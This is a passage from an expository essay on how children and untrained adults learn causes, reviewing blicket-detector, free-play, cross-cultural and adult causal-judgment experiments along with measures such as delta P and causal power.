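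Their second experiment had 74 children, mostly aged four and five, and 82 undergraduates. One group saw blocks that either set off the machine singly or not at all, another saw blocks that set it off only in a particular pair, and a third saw neither demonstration. Everyone then watched the same tests of three new blocks, D, E and F. D failed alone three times and E failed alone once. The machine then went off for D and F together, for all three blocks, and for D and F again. If one blicket is enough to set off the machine, F must be the blicket and D is not, but if the machine needs two, D is probably a blicket as well.

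After seeing the paired blocks, 92% of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When asked which blocks they would use to turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose more than one, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. None of the 25 children who had seen blocks work singly chose more than one, so a general liking for using several blocks doesn't explain the children's choices. Association doesn't explain why the children chose D more often than E, because the machine had played in half of each block's tests.

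The experimenters had told everyone that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, to hint that one blicket might not contain enough, but the adults made little use of the hint. Lucas and colleagues suggest that adults have met so many cases in which one cause is enough that they need more evidence to accept anything else, which usually serves them well. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) adds a second possibility, that young minds are generally more flexible and exploratory, though less efficient. *When children are better learners than adults are* (Gopnik, 2017) reports the same pattern among children in Peru.

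If the strong cultural claim is right, untrained people should be worse at causal inference than trained people. Here, university students did worse than children who had not finished kindergarten, on a task that could not be solved by tracking correlations alone. However, the task tested only one, unusual kind of rule.

### What children try when nobody tells them to

In all these tasks the children mostly watched and answered questions. In two other sets of experiments, researchers left children alone with a toy to see what they would do.

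In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) tested 64 children, with an average age of four years and nine months, using a red box with two levers. Pressing the levers made a toy duck and a straw puppet pop up in the middle of the box, but nobody could see which lever moved which. In one group, the child and the experimenter always pressed their levers at the same moment, so the evidence was confounded and each lever might have worked the duck, the puppet, both or neither. The other three groups also saw the levers pressed separately. The experimenter then put the red box beside a new yellow one, said "Go ahead and play", and walked away for a minute.

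Children usually prefer a new toy. Two of the groups that had seen the levers work separately spent longer with the new yellow box, and the third divided its time about equally. The children with confounded evidence spent longer with the familiar red box. Twelve of these 16 children pressed each lever on its own at some point, which was enough to find out what each one did. Between 31% and 50% of the children in the other groups did the same, although they already knew what each lever did and spent less time with the red box.

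A related paper, *Word, thought, and deed*, reports that four-year-olds also explore more when an object does something unexpected for its kind. But a child who plays longer with a puzzling toy and pushes things at random will eventually push the levers separately. The lever experiment shows that preschoolers notice confounding and are curious about it, but not that they know how to remove it.

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, studied how preschoolers investigate causes during play. Sixty children, about four and a half years old, watched an experimenter put four plastic beads on a machine one at a time. All four beads set off the machine for one group, but only two did for the other two groups. The experimenter then brought out two new pairs of beads, one that snapped apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the machine, and the child then had a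 minute to play.

Which test is useful depends on what the child has already seen. Suppose half of all beads work and a pair sets off the machine. Three possibilities remain, all equally likely: only the left bead works, only the right one does, or both do. The child's uncertainty is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Putting the pair back on the machine removes none of it. If the child tests the left bead alone and it fails, which happens one time in three, the right bead must be the one that works. If the left bead works, two possibilities are left, or one bit. On average 0.67 bits remain, so the test removes about 0.92 bits. A child who believes that every bead works has no uncertainty for the test to remove.

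Among children who had seen every bead work, 1 of 20 took the pair of beads apart and tested each one separately. In the two groups that had seen only half the beads work, 9 of 20 and 10 of 20 did. The groups did not differ in how varied their play was, so uncertainty had not simply made the children busier.

All of these children had watched the experimenter test single beads and might have copied that. In a second experiment, 40 children therefore got only the glued pair. Some of them stood it on end, so that one bead touched the machine, and then turned it over to try the other. Nobody had shown them this, and the researchers only thought of it after seeing children do it in a pilot. Again, 9 of 20 children did this within the minute when only some beads worked, compared with 1 of 20 when all did. So in this very simple setting, some preschoolers invent a way to test one possible cause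 at a time, mostly when there is something to find out.

### Control as a guide

The world allows too many experiments for a learner to consider every possible causal graph and work out the most informative test. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose that children pursue the simpler aim of finding things they can control. The proposal draws on the idea of empowerment from research on artificial agents. An agent has high empowerment when it can bring about many different outcomes and its actions reliably determine which one occurs. A dimmer gives more empowerment than an ordinary light switch, and a dial that sets the brightness at random gives less than either.

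The researchers showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines on a screen. Each machine had three slots and made stars. One made stars of the same size whichever slot the participant used. One made large, medium and small stars at random. The third made a large star from the large slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a small one from the small slot. The formal measure of empowerment is mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If people use the slots equally often, the choice of slot gives 1.58 bits of information about the star's size in the third machine and none in the others.

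The machines then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. 46% of the children and 81% of the adults correctly chose that slot on the third machine. When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the third. In a second study, each machine controlled either the size or the brightness of its stars and varied the other at random. About seven in ten children picked the right machine for making things bigger or brighter.

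So children can recognise what they can control and use it. It is less clear whether they seek control, because anyone who has to make a particular star needs a machine that can make it, whatever their motives. Asking which machine they would keep to play with is a better test of motive, and the children's choices were spread evenly over the three. Both children and adults chose the random machine more often when the question was about play, which looks more like curiosity about surprising things than a wish for control.

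The best evidence that babies are motivated to learn what their actions cause comes from experiments with mobiles they could move by kicking. Yiu and colleagues note that the babies kept kicking when they were hardly looking at the mobile any more, and smiled when its movement depended on what they did but not when it moved regardless. The babies also alternated between kicking and lying still. Lying still briefly gives up the reward of seeing the mobile move, but it lets the baby compare what happens with and without the kick.

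### How much the adult contributes

In a blicket task, an adult has already decided that the blocks matter, rather than the table or the time of day. The adult places the blocks on the machine in an informative order and often says that blickets "make the machine go". Because the adult has done most of the work of designing the experiment, a defender of the strong cultural claim could say that the children only read off the result. The adult also chooses when to place each block, so no confounder links the blocks to the music, just as none linked the baby's kicks to the mobile. A child who had never distinguished seeing from doing would do just as well on this task, but would go wrong in the ice cream town, where there is a confounder.

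This objection is right about the choice of variables. The worked example has only four possibilities because the activation law and the set-up exclude all the others. The machines are also unusually reliable. Griffiths and colleagues compare flipping a light switch, where one try is convincing, with taking a pill for a headache, which might have gone away anyway. Sobel cites several studies in which preschoolers had trouble comparing probabilities. In another study he describes, four-year-olds who saw something work only some of the time preferred to try a different action that the experimenter had kept hidden, as if they suspected an unseen cause that worked every time.

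The objection doesn't explain the children's inferences. The four-year-olds who had seen rare blickets and those who had seen common ones watched the same final test, and the adult told neither group what to conclude about B. Their answers differed because they combined that test with what they had seen before. A clear demonstration by an adult makes it easier for children to combine the evidence, but they still have to combine it themselves.

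The free-play experiments address another part of the objection, that adults always supply the interventions. Nobody told the children to separate the levers or stand the beads on end. In the lever experiment, the adult gave instructions only about pressing, releasing and taking turns, and did not mention what caused what. Cook and colleagues did use causal language, saying "I wonder what makes the machine go?" just before the children played. They also acknowledge that the children might have worked out during the experiment that it was useful to test beads singly, by comparing the single beads they understood with the pairs they did not.

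Neither experiment tested whether the children learned anything from what they did. Schulz and Bonawitz cite another study in which preschoolers did learn how a toy's gears were connected from evidence they had produced in play. But in all these cases an adult had reduced the problem to two levers or two beads, and older children often fail to control variables when there are more of them. No child had to suspect a confounder that was not part of the toy. Many of the children in the lever experiment were visitors to a science museum, who may be keener than most to find out how things work.

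Seeing an adult act matters more for younger children. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, and a light came on. When asked to make the light come on, the children pushed the car into the same block. When the car had moved by itself, they learned to predict the light, looking towards it when the car hit the block, but they did not push the car themselves. Two-year-olds therefore seem to need to see a person act before they can turn a correlation into an action of their own. The standard blicket task can't show when children stop needing this help, because a person places every block.

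## What children take from other people, and how cultures differ

The toy car experiment published by Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik in 2012 found a gap between predicting an effect and trying to produce it. Goddu and Gopnik add that three-year-olds showed the same gap, while four-year-olds pushed the car whether or not they had seen a person do it. This is some of the best evidence for the moderate cultural claim. If young children can use a correlation only after watching someone else use it, and later manage without that help, other people may make their causal understanding general.

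### A block, a wire and a plane

Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, had already found this gap with a different toy. Each child watched a block slide across a stage, apparently by itself, and touch a second block, the base. A toy plane connected to the base by an orange wire immediately lit up and spun. (A hidden assistant worked the block and the plane.) After four showings, the researchers kept the plane still when the block touched the base, and most children looked at the plane, expecting it to spin.

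The experimenter then gave the child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" If the child hadn't put the block against the base after a minute, the experimenter pushed it most of the way there and gave the child another turn. The plane never spun for the children. To succeed, a child had to move the block to the base and then look up at the plane, as if expecting something to happen.

The toddlers in the table were about two years old and the preschoolers nearly four.

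| What the children saw or heard | Moved the block to the base unprompted | Then looked for the plane to spin, prompted or not |
|---|---|---|
| Preschoolers: block slides by itself | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Toddlers: block slides by itself | 0 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| The same, but the plane never fails | 1 of 15 | 1 of 14 |
| A hand pushes the block | 12 of 18 | 13 of 16 |
| Block slides by itself, then a hand pushes it once | 8 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
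| Block slides by itself, plane plugged straight into the base | 10 of 18 | 11 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you make it go?" | 12 of 18 | 8 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you turn on the toy?" | 9 of 18 | 10 of 16 |
| "See the block? Here it goes!" | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The toddlers who failed were interested in the block and able to move it. They slid it about and banged it, and after the experimenters showed them how it could work the plane, they did it again and again.

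The toddlers who saw a single push had learned about the plane from a block that nobody touched, and when the hand pushed the block, the plane didn't spin. More than half still succeeded. They had evidently guessed what the person was trying to do, and then tried it themselves. The toddlers in the second row also saw a hand push the block when the experimenter prompted them, but that push stopped short of the base, and none of them looked at the plane afterwards. Perhaps an unfinished push gives a child too little information to guess the person's goal.

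Bonawitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with bath time. A toddler may know that her mother made the water flow by turning the tap, but only her mother realises that steam is fogging the mirror.

Watching people also helps toddlers learn about causes that don't always work. In *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (2015), an adult used two objects that each produced an effect only some of the time. Nobody explained anything to the toddlers, but they chose the more reliable object, even when both had produced the effect the same number of times and one had needed more tries. Evans's doubt about probabilistic relations therefore needs some qualification, at least when learners watch a person try only two objects.

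### What the words do

The meaning of the causal sentence in the table, "the block can make it go", seems to have mattered more than its exact words. Hearing "make it go" again in the request that followed might have helped toddlers connect what they saw with what the experimenter wanted, but the group that heard "turn on the toy" did at least as well. Drawing attention to the block without causal words led more toddlers to move it, but only one of them looked for the plane to spin. Hearing a causal request at the end wasn't enough on its own either, since every group heard one.

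Two related papers suggest that the problem was more than a reluctance to act. Adults expect a block to work a machine only if it touches the machine. In Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), *Mind the Gap*, a screen hid where the block would meet the base. Toddlers expected the two to touch only when an unseen person could have set the block moving. Bonawitz, Horowitz and colleagues (2009), in *The Block Makes It Go*, found that causal language also led toddlers to expect contact. If toddlers had understood the cause all along and were just slow to use it, they should have expected contact in every case.

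Bonawitz and colleagues offer two explanations of how language contributes to children's understanding of causes. Babies and many animals can predict events, are sensitive to contact between objects and learn the effects of their own actions. These abilities may start out separate, and words such as "make" may join them into a single idea of cause, because adults use the same word for what a block does and for what a child does. Culture would then help to create the concept. Alternatively, toddlers may already have the concept but apply it to few events until adults tell them where else it applies, in which case culture would mainly widen the range of things that children treat as causes.

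### The laughing puppet

Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012) separated these explanations in *Giving the Giggles*. They repeated the experiment with the block sliding by itself, but for some toddlers they replaced the plane with a puppet that laughed when the block touched the base. No adult pushed the block or said what it could do. All 15 toddlers who moved the block then looked to see if the puppet would laugh, whereas only 5 of 15 looked when the experiment used the plane.

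The puppet might just have been more fun, so another group met the laughing puppet before each showing and watched the plane with it there. Only 6 of 15 looked at the plane after moving the block. For a fourth group, the researchers blindfolded the puppet, put a wall in front of it and explained that it couldn't see or hear. It still laughed whenever the blocks touched, so the correlation was just as good, but only 5 of 15 toddlers expected their own action to make it laugh. The toddlers were apparently considering whether the block *could* make the puppet laugh, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only tracking how often the two events happened together.

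Muentener and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds already have a general concept of cause that connects prediction with action. They think toddlers fail with the plane because they don't understand how a wire can carry an effect. The results in the table for the plane plugged into the base fit this view, as does an older experiment that Bonawitz and colleagues describe. In that experiment, 14-month-olds saw a cloth move by itself and push a toy along, and then pushed the cloth themselves.

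Two-year-olds also seem to expect unexplained events to have causes. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, some toddlers saw a light come on for no visible reason. When an experimenter later pressed a button that these toddlers had never seen work, 11 of 16 looked at the light. Among toddlers who had instead seen a person turn the light on, only 4 of 16 looked.

A puppet with eyes resembles a person, though, so toddlers may still need an agent in the event, even if that agent is only acted on. Goddu and Gopnik could therefore still be right that fully impersonal causal understanding appears only at about four. But I think the puppet result makes it hard to believe that children get the concept of cause from language. It seems more likely that other people help them apply a concept they already have.

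### Age as a confounder

Between two and four, children hear a great deal of causal talk, but their memory and self-control also improve, their brains mature, and they encounter plenty of toys with wires and batteries. Age therefore confounds any comparison of toddlers with preschoolers. Four-year-olds might succeed with the plane because of what adults have told them, or they might have succeeded at that age anyway.

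The experiment with causal words avoids this problem, because the researchers decided which toddlers heard the words. But it measured how a sentence affected a child's behaviour with one toy over the next few minutes, so it can't show that two years of such sentences teach a child to do without them. The groups were also small, and Bonawitz and colleagues warn against relying heavily on comparisons between their experiments, because they didn't randomly assign children to the different experiments.

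Goddu and Gopnik note that many of the first words children use, such as "allgone" and "more", are about causal events. At first children use these words only for things they have done themselves, and they gradually extend them to other events. If language alone made causal understanding general, one might expect children to use the words broadly from the start. But a child could also broaden both the word and the idea by listening to adults, so this pattern doesn't settle which broadens first.

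A better test would study children whose brains have matured but who have heard or seen little language. This is often true of deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, and psychologists have found that they tend to be late in understanding other people's false beliefs. If these children succeeded with the plane at the usual age, causal talk could hardly explain why children succeed. If they were late with the plane too, the moderate claim would have much stronger support than it has now.

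### Causal reasoning as a cognitive gadget

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) goes further than Bonawitz and colleagues, arguing that culture gives people ways of thinking as well as things to think about. These cognitive gadgets include language, imitation, working out what others are thinking, and causal reasoning. She argues that genes gave humans only modest advantages over other apes, namely a friendlier temperament, attention to faces and voices from birth, and better general powers of learning and self-control. Children use these advantages to build the more specialised abilities from what they learn in dealing with other people.

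Her clearest example is reading. Skilled readers have mental mechanisms dedicated to print, but writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for genes for reading to have evolved. So culture can produce a new mental mechanism, at least in this case.

To find out which other abilities have the same origin, Heyes separates three sources of information: nature (what we inherit through genes), nurture (what we learn directly from our surroundings) and culture (what we inherit through other people). If a child's surroundings contain too little information to explain an ability, genes must supply the rest. If they contain enough, the child may have learned it, and the next step is to check whether the ability varies with what only other people can pass on. For causal reasoning, the theory predicts that children will reason differently if the people around them explain and teach differently,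 and that teaching can produce the ability where it was missing.

Very little of her evidence is about causal reasoning. Her four detailed case studies cover choosing whom to learn from, imitation, understanding other minds, and language. On imitation, for instance, she can cite a large study that tested newborns on eleven gestures and found no sign that they copied any of them. That is a problem for anyone who thinks imitation is inborn, but it has no bearing on whether children need other people to understand causes. The comparison with reading doesn't help much either, because whole societies have lived without writing, while nobody has described a society whose members can't tell what their own actions cause.

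Universality doesn't refute her theory, since language is also universal and she counts it as a gadget. But she grants that babies inherit, among other things, a pleasure in events they can predict or control. Much the same pleasure keeps a baby kicking at a mobile. So even on her view, babies don't need culture to start learning what their own actions do. Her theory is a version of the moderate claim and doesn't support the strong one.

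The philosophers Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers object that Heyes offers a false choice between gadgets and fully formed instincts. Most of her opponents hold a middle position, that children have inborn mechanisms for learning about particular subjects. A child could be born ready to learn about causes and still need to hear about wires. Goodman and colleagues propose another alternative, that each child works out the idea of causation from evidence. In Heyes's terms, this would make causal reasoning a product of nurture, with no need for culture.

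Children also need some causal reasoning before they can learn from other people. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues, 2012) describes the problem facing a child who watches an adult use a blicket detector. If a block fails, the adult may not know what she is doing. If she says she does know, she may have chosen that block to teach the child. To learn from her, the child has to consider what caused her to act as she did. Culture therefore can't be the source of all causal reasoning, though a more advanced kind could still be a gadget that children acquire with the help of a simpler one.

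### Copying steps that do nothing

Babies are selective about what they copy. Goddu and Gopnik describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. Many then used their own foreheads. But when the adult was wrapped in a blanket and couldn't use her hands, the babies used theirs. They seemed to realise that she had used her forehead because of the blanket.

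Older children can be less selective. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps did nothing, which was visible when the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps, but the children still copied them, which psychologists call overimitation.

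One explanation for overimitation is that children assume anything an adult does on purpose is necessary. In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues found that children kept copying useless steps even after being told to leave out anything silly. On this view, overimitation is a mistake about causes that comes from trusting people too much. Bender (2020), in *What Is Causal Cognition?*, favours a social explanation, in which children copy because they care about how things are customarily done. She notes that the tendency grows stronger in adults, who presumably know that tapping a box does nothing.

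Jennifer Clegg and Cristine Legare compared 142 children aged six to eight in the United States and Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation where many people live by subsistence farming. In both countries, children copied more exactly when the task looked like a custom than when it looked practical. Children in Vanuatu copied the practical task more closely than American children did. Clegg and Legare suggest that adults there may value conformity more.

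This cultural difference in how children learn from others isn't clearly a difference in causal reasoning. A child who copies every step may believe that they all matter, or may think it polite to include them. Overimitation lets children learn a working procedure efficiently, but it is a poor way to find out why the procedure works, because they never leave out a step to see whether it is needed.

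### The same test in different countries

Few researchers have given the same causal learning task to people from different cultures. Adrienne Wente and colleagues tested more than 400 people, including low-income four- and five-year-olds in Peru and the United States, on machines like those American undergraduates had failed to figure out. Goddu and Gopnik report that the low-income children in both countries learned as well as middle-class American children. Wente and colleagues did find some differences, but in the low-income American group, not the Peruvian one, so national culture is unlikely to explain them.

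Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues found a clearer difference between countries. Their experiments used a machine that responds to a relation between two blocks, for example by playing music only when the blocks match. *Toddlers Infer Higher-Order Relational Principles in Causal Learning* had shown that children of 18 to 30 months can learn such a rule from a few examples. Yet American three-year-olds, though older, tend to fail. Carstensen and colleagues found no such failure among three-year-olds in China. When the evidence fitted both a rule about single objects and a rule about relations, Chinese children preferred the relational rule and American children preferred the object rule.

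These preferences needn't mean that the children reason differently. Suppose one child starts 70% confident that machines respond to relations and another starts 30% confident. Evidence that fits both rules equally well changes neither child's confidence, so they give different answers even if they treat evidence identically. Now suppose they see a result that is certain under the relational rule but has only a one in five chance under the object rule. By Bayes' rule, the first child's confidence in the relational rule rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92%, and the second child's rises to about 68%, so both now favour that rule.

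On this reading, growing up in the United States teaches children to expect single objects to be causes, and this expectation temporarily interferes with learning the relational rule. Experience would then affect causal learning by changing which explanations children try first, but American toddlers could already learn the rule before this bias developed.

Most other cultural comparisons concern what people believe causes what. In 2003 Kaiping Peng and Eric Knowles asked Chinese and American adults who had never studied physics to explain eight physical events. The Americans attributed the events more to an object's own properties, such as its weight, and the Chinese more to its surroundings, such as water or air. Both kinds of factor affect whether something sinks or floats. In a second study, Peng and Knowles reminded Chinese Americans of either their Asian or their American identity,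 and their explanations shifted accordingly, but only if they had studied little physics. Priming effects have often failed to replicate, so the second study is weaker evidence. Neither study gave people data from which to work out an unfamiliar cause.

Bender, who set out the wider evidence with Sieghard Beller in a 2019 review, thinks it is a mistake to separate reasoning from beliefs so neatly. What people know about a subject affects how they reason about it. Those who know how something works can think through the mechanism, while others have to go by its resemblance to familiar things. Culture also affects how people classify events. People in Western cultures tend to sort them into physical, biological and social kinds according to what things are like in themselves, while people in some Indigenous American traditions group them by how they interact. Language can direct attention too.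 "The climate is changing" leaves out a cause that "humans are changing the climate" includes, and such differences in wording can alter what people remember and whom they blame.

She is right that blicket experiments strip away most of what people normally use to understand causes. That also makes them useful here, because two people can use the same method and reach different conclusions about a sinking stone. Of the comparisons described here, only Wente's and Carstensen's gave people new evidence to learn from. One found broadly similar learning, and the other found different starting assumptions.

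The samples are far too limited to support a general conclusion about human cultures. Two or three countries can't represent the rest, and China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much their people value independence. Most of the toddlers who saw the plane were white, middle-class visitors to a science museum. None of the cross-cultural learning tasks contained a confounder, so they couldn't show whether some cultures prepare people better than others for a problem like the ice cream town. Goddu and Gopnik list several differences that researchers haven't yet compared systematically, including when children start school, how freely adults let them explore, and whether adults welcome their questions. A community where adults seldom explain things to small children would be a particularly good place to repeat the experiment with the block and the plane.

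## How untrained adults tell causes from correlations

Evans was writing about people past infancy when he said that spurious causal inference seems to be everywhere among those who haven't learned to avoid it. Psychologists have tested adults on problems they rarely give to small children, including some with confounders. Most participants were university students, who had schooling but no special training in causal inference. They did well on some parts of causal reasoning and surprisingly badly on others.

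### A broken component

Suppose a machine has two parts, and part A makes part B run. If you notice that B has stopped, you should suspect that A has stopped too. But if a friend stopped B by jamming it with a screwdriver, you have no reason to suspect A, because that intervention explains why B stopped.

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, asked 78 Brown University students about an imaginary rocketship in which A caused B to operate. About half were asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", and 68% said yes. The others were asked to suppose that something prevented B from operating, and 89% said yes. Almost everyone said that B would not operate without A, so they had understood that A caused B. The first question didn't say why B was off, and many students probably imagined someone switching it off, which would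 help explain why as many as 68% said yes.

In another experiment, 238 students at the University of Texas read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had occurred. 79% said that A would still have occurred if B had not. For some students, the researchers replaced each "A causes B" with "if A then B", and only 36% of these students said that A would still be true if B were false. They had some reason to answer differently, because in ordinary logic "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A". The word "causes" evidently led people to imagine B's absence as something imposed from outside, which would not affect A.

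These students had no data, so they can't have been tracking correlations. But they were reasoning about sentences, and someone who handles causal sentences well might still draw the wrong causal conclusions from observations.

### Hormones and chimpanzees

In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) gave people observations and then asked them about interventions. In one experiment, 48 students at the University of Göttingen read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half read that pixin was thought to cause both sonin and xanthan, a graph with the same shape as the one for sun, shorts and ice cream. The others read that sonin was thought to cause pixin, and pixin to cause xanthan. All the students then studied the same records of 20 animals, of which eight had high levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels of all three, and four had a mixture.

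The students next imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In some questions a doctor had observed that the animals' sonin was high or normal, and in others the doctor had raised or lowered it with an injection. The table gives the average estimates, with the correct answers in brackets.

| What the students believed | Sonin found high | Sonin raised | Sonin found normal | Sonin lowered |
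|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes sonin and xanthan | 14.8 (16) | 9.0 (10) | 3.3 (4) | 6.3 (10) |
| Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan | 13.7 (16) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 3.1 (4) |

If pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, injecting sonin does not affect xanthan, and about half of the animals will have high xanthan anyway. The students' estimates of how many animals would have high xanthan fell from 14.8 when sonin was found to be high to 9.0 when it was injected, which is close to the right answer. If sonin starts the chain, the estimate should be the same whether sonin is found to be high or raised by injection. The students' two estimates were nearly identical in this case, so the drop in the first case was not simply due to trusting injections less.

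The records contained no injections, so nobody could have learned by trial and error what an injection does. Someone who knew only how often the substances rose together would have given the same answers whichever graph they had read about. Blaisdell and colleagues later looked for the same ability in rats. The students' results are much easier to interpret, because no lever interfered with their responses and the chain provides a clear comparison.

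Individual answers varied widely around these averages. Estimates for the raised sonin had a standard deviation of almost 6 animals, so many students were far from 10, and some probably answered as if the doctor had only observed the sonin level. The students also did worse when the doctor lowered the sonin. Some participants in a similar experiment said they thought lowering one substance below its normal level might lower another too.

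A student who was guessing could also have said "about half" and been right. To check this, Waldmann and Hagmayer ran a version with 32 students in which a bacterium caused both stomach trouble and antibodies in dogs. For some students 16 of the 20 dogs in the records were infected, and for others only 4. The students then imagined 20 untested dogs, all of which had received a substance that upsets the stomach. The substance has no effect on antibodies, but some of the dogs will be infected anyway, so the best estimates of how many have antibodies are 15 in 20 where infection is common and 5 in 20 where it is rare. The students' estimates averaged 13.3 and 8.3, which leaned towards the middle but showed clearly that they had used the records. A further experiment changed the strength of the causal links instead. The estimates moved in the right direction, but by much less than they should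 have, and the difference was barely significant.

In all these experiments the researchers told the students what the causal graph was. This is often realistic, because people usually have some idea what could cause what before they see any figures. But it removes the hardest part of the ice cream problem, which is working out that the sun belongs in the graph and the arrow from shorts to ice cream doesn't.

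### Working out the graph

Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 Brown undergraduates to work out a causal graph for themselves. In one cover story, the students played engineers testing a rocket. High temperature caused high pressure 80% of the time, high pressure caused a launch 80% of the time, and neither high pressure nor a launch ever happened without its cause. The students watched 50 tests and then chose among five graphs.

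The most popular choice by far was a graph in which temperature and pressure each affect the launch but are not connected to each other. The data ruled this out. Of the 50 tests, 25 had low temperature and 20 had high pressure, so if the two were unconnected, about ten tests should have had both. None did. The cover story may have encouraged the mistake by introducing both factors as relevant to the launch, but the students had the evidence to correct it.

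The students did better on a matching task in which they could set the temperature or the pressure (or the equivalents in the other story) themselves. They chose the correct graph more often than any other, though their choices overall were still not reliably different from guessing. The improvement was clearer on a finer test, which checked whether their estimates reflected the fact that once the pressure is known, also knowing the temperature doesn't help predict the launch. The estimates of 19 of the 33 students did so after intervening, compared with 8 after only watching.

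*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four further studies confirming that people who intervened chose the right graph more often. Interventions provide information that observations can't, but this did not explain the improvement. Participants seemed to rely on timing, treating whatever changed just after they acted as something they had caused. A baby kicking at a mobile can use the same cue. It works well when effects follow quickly and little else is going on, but poorly for a medicine that takes a week to work.

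These results support Evans's narrower point about probabilistic relations among three or more variables. Even with all the relevant cases in front of them, bright university students mostly failed to infer a three-variable causal graph from the frequencies.

### How strong is a cause?

Many experiments on adults use a simpler problem, in which one possible cause either affects an outcome or doesn't. Psychologists have two standard measures of how strong such a cause is. The older one, called delta P, is the difference that the cause makes to the probability of the effect:

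ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

Suppose 90% of patients who take a drug recover, and so do 60% of those who don't take it. Then ΔP is 0.30. But 60 in every 100 patients would have recovered anyway, so the drug had a chance to help only the other 40, and it cured 30 of them. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argued that people are trying to estimate this second quantity, which she called causal power:

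causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(e | not c)) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

To derive the formula, suppose the drug produces recovery with probability *p* and everything else independently produces it with probability *b*. A treated patient recovers if either works, which has probability *p* + *b* − *pb*. An untreated patient recovers with probability *b*. The difference between these probabilities is *p*(1 − *b*), and dividing by 1 − *b* leaves *p*.

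Cheng's account explains some sensible judgments that ΔP alone can't. She once had an allergy test in which a doctor scratched her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives came up at every spot, because she was also allergic to being scratched. ΔP was zero for every food, yet the doctor didn't conclude that the foods were harmless. In the formula, causal power is then zero divided by zero, so the test provided no information. For causes that *prevent* an effect, the denominator becomes P(e | not c), so a test is uninformative when the effect never occurs without the cause, as when a headache pill is tested on people who don't have headaches.

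If Cheng is right, people should judge the drug in the example to be stronger than one that raises recovery from 0 to 30%, although ΔP is the same for both. Several experiments she reviews found differences in this direction. But David Shanks and a colleague reported in 2000 that ΔP also influenced people's ratings when causal power stayed the same, so her measure does not fully describe how people judge causal strength.

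Neither measure can identify a confounder. In the ice cream town, shorts have a ΔP of 0.30, just like the drug, and the second formula would give them a causal power of 0.375. These figures don't measure what shorts do, because the formula assumes that other causes are equally common whether or not the candidate cause is present. Cheng's example is a person who notices that breast-feeding mothers are more absent-minded than other mothers of young babies. If the person realises that breast-feeding mothers also get up more at night, they will hesitate to blame breast-feeding.

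She predicts that even untrained people, including children, will allow for an alternative cause in this way if they know about it and realise that it goes together with the candidate. But she thinks that allowing for causes they have *not* thought of requires explicit knowledge of the principle. This view is very close to the weak cultural claim.

In *Acting as Intuitive Scientists* (1996), Barbara Spellman tested whether people control for a known alternative cause. People saw a series of plants that each received a red liquid, a blue liquid, both or neither, and learned whether each plant bloomed. In three conditions, the red liquid's overall ΔP (the bloom rate with the liquid minus the rate without it) was 0.5, zero and −0.5, but these differences came entirely from how often it was paired with the blue liquid. The red liquid made no difference among plants that had all received the blue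 liquid, or among plants that had all gone without it. People's ratings of the red liquid did not vary across the three conditions, so they had held the blue liquid fixed. In three other conditions, the blue liquid's overall ΔP was always zero, but its effect with the red liquid held fixed was positive, zero or negative, and people's ratings followed that effect.

So people without special training can control for a confounder in their heads, at least roughly. But the confounder in these experiments was easy to notice, because it was a brightly coloured liquid that people already regarded as a possible fertiliser. The observer in the ice cream town who never recorded the weather has no such cue to the confounder.

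### A drug that does nothing

The best-known error is to see a causal link in data that contain no confounder and no correlation. Helena Matute and her colleagues at the University of Deusto in Spain have studied this illusion of causality for many years. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes the usual experiment. People see the records of patients with an invented disease, one at a time, showing whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. They then rate the drug's effectiveness, usually from 0 to 100. The experimenter has made recovery equally common with and without the drug, so the right answer is 0.

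In *Expensive seems better*, 72% of patients recovered whether or not they had taken the drug, but participants still thought it helped somewhat. They thought it helped more if they believed it was expensive. This causal illusion is strongest when recovery is common and most of the patients take the drug, according to *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*.

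An invented example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose 32 of 40 patients take a useless drug and 8 don't, and three-quarters of each group recover. Then 24 patients recover with the drug and only 6 without it. Someone who judges by the number of recoveries will think the drug works. If 20 patients take it and 20 don't, 15 recover in each group, so the same comparison no longer favors the drug.

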